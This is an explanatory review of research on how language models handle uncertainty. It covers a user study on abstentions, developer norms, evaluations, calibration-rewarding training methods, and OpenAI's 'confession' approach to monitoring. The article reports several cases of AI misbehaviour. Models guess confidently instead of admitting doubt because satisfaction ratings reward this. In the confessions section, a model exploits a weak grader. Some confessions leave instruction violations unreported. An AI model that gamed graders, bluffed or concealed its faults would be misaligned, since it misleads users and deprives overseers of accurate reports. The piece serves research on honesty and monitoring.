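In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 US adults each rated 18 chatbot answers on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, some correct and some deliberately false. One group saw only these answers. The other groups also saw two or four replies of "I am unable to answer that question", either alone or with a reason such as "as I found conflicting information".

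On a five-point satisfaction scale, people rated correct answers about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and false answers well above abstentions. Abstentions without a reason averaged 1.2. The group that saw no abstentions gave an average rating of 3.38, which implies roughly 3.8 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones. Participants also rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones, so they had some sense of which answers were false.

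When participants saw only two abstentions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with an abstention from 1.23 to 1.91. When they saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could be due to chance. Even when abstentions were rare and came with a reason, they satisfied people about a point less than falsehoods did. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train on such ratings could teach a model to guess. Their figures suggest that a guess would get higher ratings than an abstention even if it had no chance of being right.

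Whether abstaining drives users away is less clear. After the session, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including trust, competence and whether they intended to use it in future, and the differences between the groups' averages could have been due to chance. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the systems that sometimes abstained 0.41 points lower than the one that always answered. They also saw a smaller difference in accuracy between correct and false answers, so the users who most want an answer every time may be the easiest to mislead.

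The design limits what can be concluded from the study, because the systems did not abstain selectively. In every group, half of the definite answers were false, whether or not the system ever abstained. Participants did not rate an abstaining system's answers as more accurate, and in fact they were no more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment, but these systems had shown no discernment. A model that abstained mainly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust. Participants also did not have to act on the answers and had no rival chatbot to switch to.

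OpenAI has responded to complaints about caution. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant followed user feedback and reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The update targeted assertive wording as well as caveats, so it may not have made the model more overconfident, but the entry gives no calibration figures.

### What developers ask for in writing

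In December 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI has revised the document at least twice since then. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, lists a larger revision on 29 October. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, changed some defaults and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. The announcement mentions neither the ranking nor uncertainty, so it is safest to treat the ranking as OpenAI's position at the end of 2025.

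In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated but also warns against too much caution. The online summary *Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic as saying that the risks of Claude being unhelpful or overly cautious are "just as real" as the risks of it being harmful or dishonest.

OpenAI's ranking does not specify how sure a model must be before it answers. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while a more cautious one answers 60 and gets 55 right and 5 wrong. The cautious model gives 15 fewer right answers and 25 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the cautious model scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.6 points. A developer who agrees with the ranking could therefore prefer either model.

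Anthropic's calibration norm does not specify how confident Claude must be before it answers. A model that says "probably 1934, but I'm only 30% sure" satisfies the norm if 30% is accurate, so the norm governs how Claude words an answer more than whether it gives one. Anthropic also writes more specific guidelines, which often contain knowledge that Claude lacks by default and which Claude should put ahead of general helpfulness. These guidelines could set a confidence threshold for medical or legal answers.

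### Whether the models comply

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o, from 2024, complied in 72% of cases. Later models did better, with 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant, 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the highest score, 89%, for GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader.

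Guo and Wolfe report that newer models improved on honesty and transparency, but give no separate figure for uncertainty. With fewer than three conversations per clause, such a figure would not be very reliable. A grader can check whether one reply contains a hedge, but it needs many replies and an answer key to judge calibration, that is, whether the model hedges the right answers.

The factual tests described earlier are better evidence, and they suggest that compliance is uneven. When one point was deducted for each error, GPT-5 scored barely more on SimpleQA than it would have by never answering. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 had a far higher hallucination rate than two versions of Gemini 4, so developers can evidently build in far more caution than some do.

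### A reward for accurate confidence

Written norms have to reach the model through training, and the usual right-or-wrong reward works against them by paying nothing for admitted doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that false confidence costs the model something. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives:

reward = c − (q − c)²

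Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer.

Take a question on which the model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. A right-or-wrong reward pays 0.6 on average whatever confidence the model states, so claiming to be certain costs nothing. The new reward depends on the stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
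|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model does best by stating 60%, the true chance that its answer is right. A model that states its true chance p scores p² on average, so it should also pick the answer most likely to be right. A second candidate with a 30% chance would score only 0.09 on average.

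Both parts of the formula are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an honest guess would lose 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Damani and colleagues also prove that not every penalty for misplaced confidence works. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, the honest guess in this example would score about −0.07 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

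This reward does not teach a model to abstain. Since p² is never below zero, the model always does at least as well by guessing, provided it labels the guess with an accurate confidence. That suits a developer who doesn't know the user's stakes, because a hospital could hide every answer below 90% confidence and a quiz app could show them all. But the interface has to display the confidence or act on it, because otherwise the user sees only the guess.

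Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, then tested the model on further HotpotQA questions and on six other sets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. (More recent work has trained the confidence of newer models by a different method, with better results on familiar material than on new material.)

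| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same, told to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 34 points | 52.6% | 39 points |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |
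| The same, without analysing its uncertainty | 61.7% | 9 points | 56.5% | 26 points |

The third and fourth rows are relevant to whether a prompt can replace training. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA by 3 points, while changing the reward reduced it by 34. The new reward lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other sets. Its benefit carried over only partly, leaving a large error of 21 points. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

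A second model, trained on maths problems, showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy on maths was about the same as with ordinary training (72.7% against 72.9%), and its calibration error was 10 points instead of 26. On other subjects, its calibration error was 25 points instead of 49, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

One variant shows that a model can become better calibrated while answering fewer questions correctly. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had this model imitate 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, written by DeepSeek-R1. On other subjects, its calibration error fell further, to 18 points, but it answered only 43.8% of questions correctly, down from 47.8% before any training. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation made the model forget some of what it knew.

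### Confidence that follows the evidence

In those experiments, each question came with a fixed set of paragraphs. A doctor or research assistant, however, has to decide after each new piece of evidence whether there is enough to answer. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) used a method called SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation) to train models to make that judgment.

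They took problems from two collections of medical cases and a third collection of questions that each require linking three facts. They wrote several versions of each problem, each with different parts of the evidence, had a model answer each version ten times, and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a copy of the model to predict that share before answering. The copy's confidence is the probability it gives to replying "A" (answer now) rather than "S" (seek more information).

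In one case, a two-day-old boy had a blocked bowel. Given his history and an X-ray, Qwen3.5-9B named the right disease in 40% of attempts. Training lowered its confidence that it had enough information from 99% to 51%. Adding the biopsy, which confirms the diagnosis, raised the success rate to 100% and the trained model's confidence to 97%. On questions in which each fact leads to the next, the untrained model almost never succeeded without the third paragraph, yet after seeing only the first two it was 71% confident that it had enough information, compared with 16% for the trained model.

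Across four models, SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised the AUROC by up to 0.16. Training only on complete evidence worked less well, so the models also needed examples with missing evidence. Accuracy did not fall, because the method doesn't change the model that answers. This also makes it safe to train with a logarithmic penalty, as Li and colleagues did, since the copy can't improve its score by giving wrong answers.

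Giving every model the same instruction to be more careful is a crude remedy, because the untrained models erred in different directions. With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three collections, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. More caution would have improved the first model's calibration and worsened that of the other two.

SuffiCE's gains carried over unevenly. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on one medical collection and tested it on the other (a lower Brier score is better):

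| Trained on | Tested on | Brier before training | Brier after training | Brier when trained on the test collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | Exam cases | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| Exam cases | Hospital admissions | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.098 |

Training on exam cases made the model better at ranking hospital admissions, raising the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75, but it made the confidence figures for those admissions worse because their overall level was wrong. One likely reason is that the model answered about half of the exam cases correctly and about four-fifths of the admissions. This is consistent with Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence matches accuracy best on data similar to the training data. A hospital that adopted such a model would have to recalibrate it on its own cases.

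### Practice on terms that don't exist

It takes fewer resources to include examples of admitted ignorance among the answers a model imitates, but it is hard to know which questions a given model can't answer. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, in *HypoTermInstruct*, avoided this problem by inventing terms and checking that they did not already exist, so no model could know what they meant. Their dataset has 11,151 questions about such terms and 31,487 responses that acknowledge uncertainty.

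In 400 training runs on Gemma 3 4B, from 2025, and the older Llama 3.1 8B, researchers replaced some ordinary examples with the new ones and compared each run with a matched control. The median gain on a test of invented terms ranged from 1.4% to 26.5%. The gain on FactScore, which checks the individual claims in longer texts about real subjects, was only 0.5% to 0.6%. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell by about 0.3%.

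Most of the benefit was therefore limited to cases similar to the training data. That makes sense if a model declines when a name is unfamiliar and answers when it is familiar, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An invented term is always unfamiliar, so the examples may train a model to respond to that cue without helping it detect when it has learned a scientist's name but none of the scientist's papers.

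### Reporting faults separately

A model can also give its usual answer and then disclose any problems with it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that does this in a second output, called a confession. When the system message includes a request for one, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

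During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. The model can therefore admit to a bluff without losing the reward it got for bluffing. OpenAI argues that this removes the conflict between pleasing a grader and telling the truth. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader that the model could exploit. Over training, the main answers scored better with the weak grader but worse with a stronger one, while the confessions became more accurate.

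The tests used tasks unlike the training data, designed to provoke faults such as hallucination and breaking instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all replies, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model did so in half of its replies, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI's post includes no figures on whether the main answers became less accurate, though the separate rewards create no direct incentive to change them.

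A confession is a second report in which the model discloses faults in its main answer. The overclaim stays in that answer, so confessions help users only if a developer requests them and shows them to users. OpenAI presents them mainly as a tool for monitoring models. It found that nearly all the faults that confessions missed occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognized its mistake. A confession can reveal a doubt that the main answer left out, but when a model gives nearly all its probability to one wrong answer, there may be no doubt to report.
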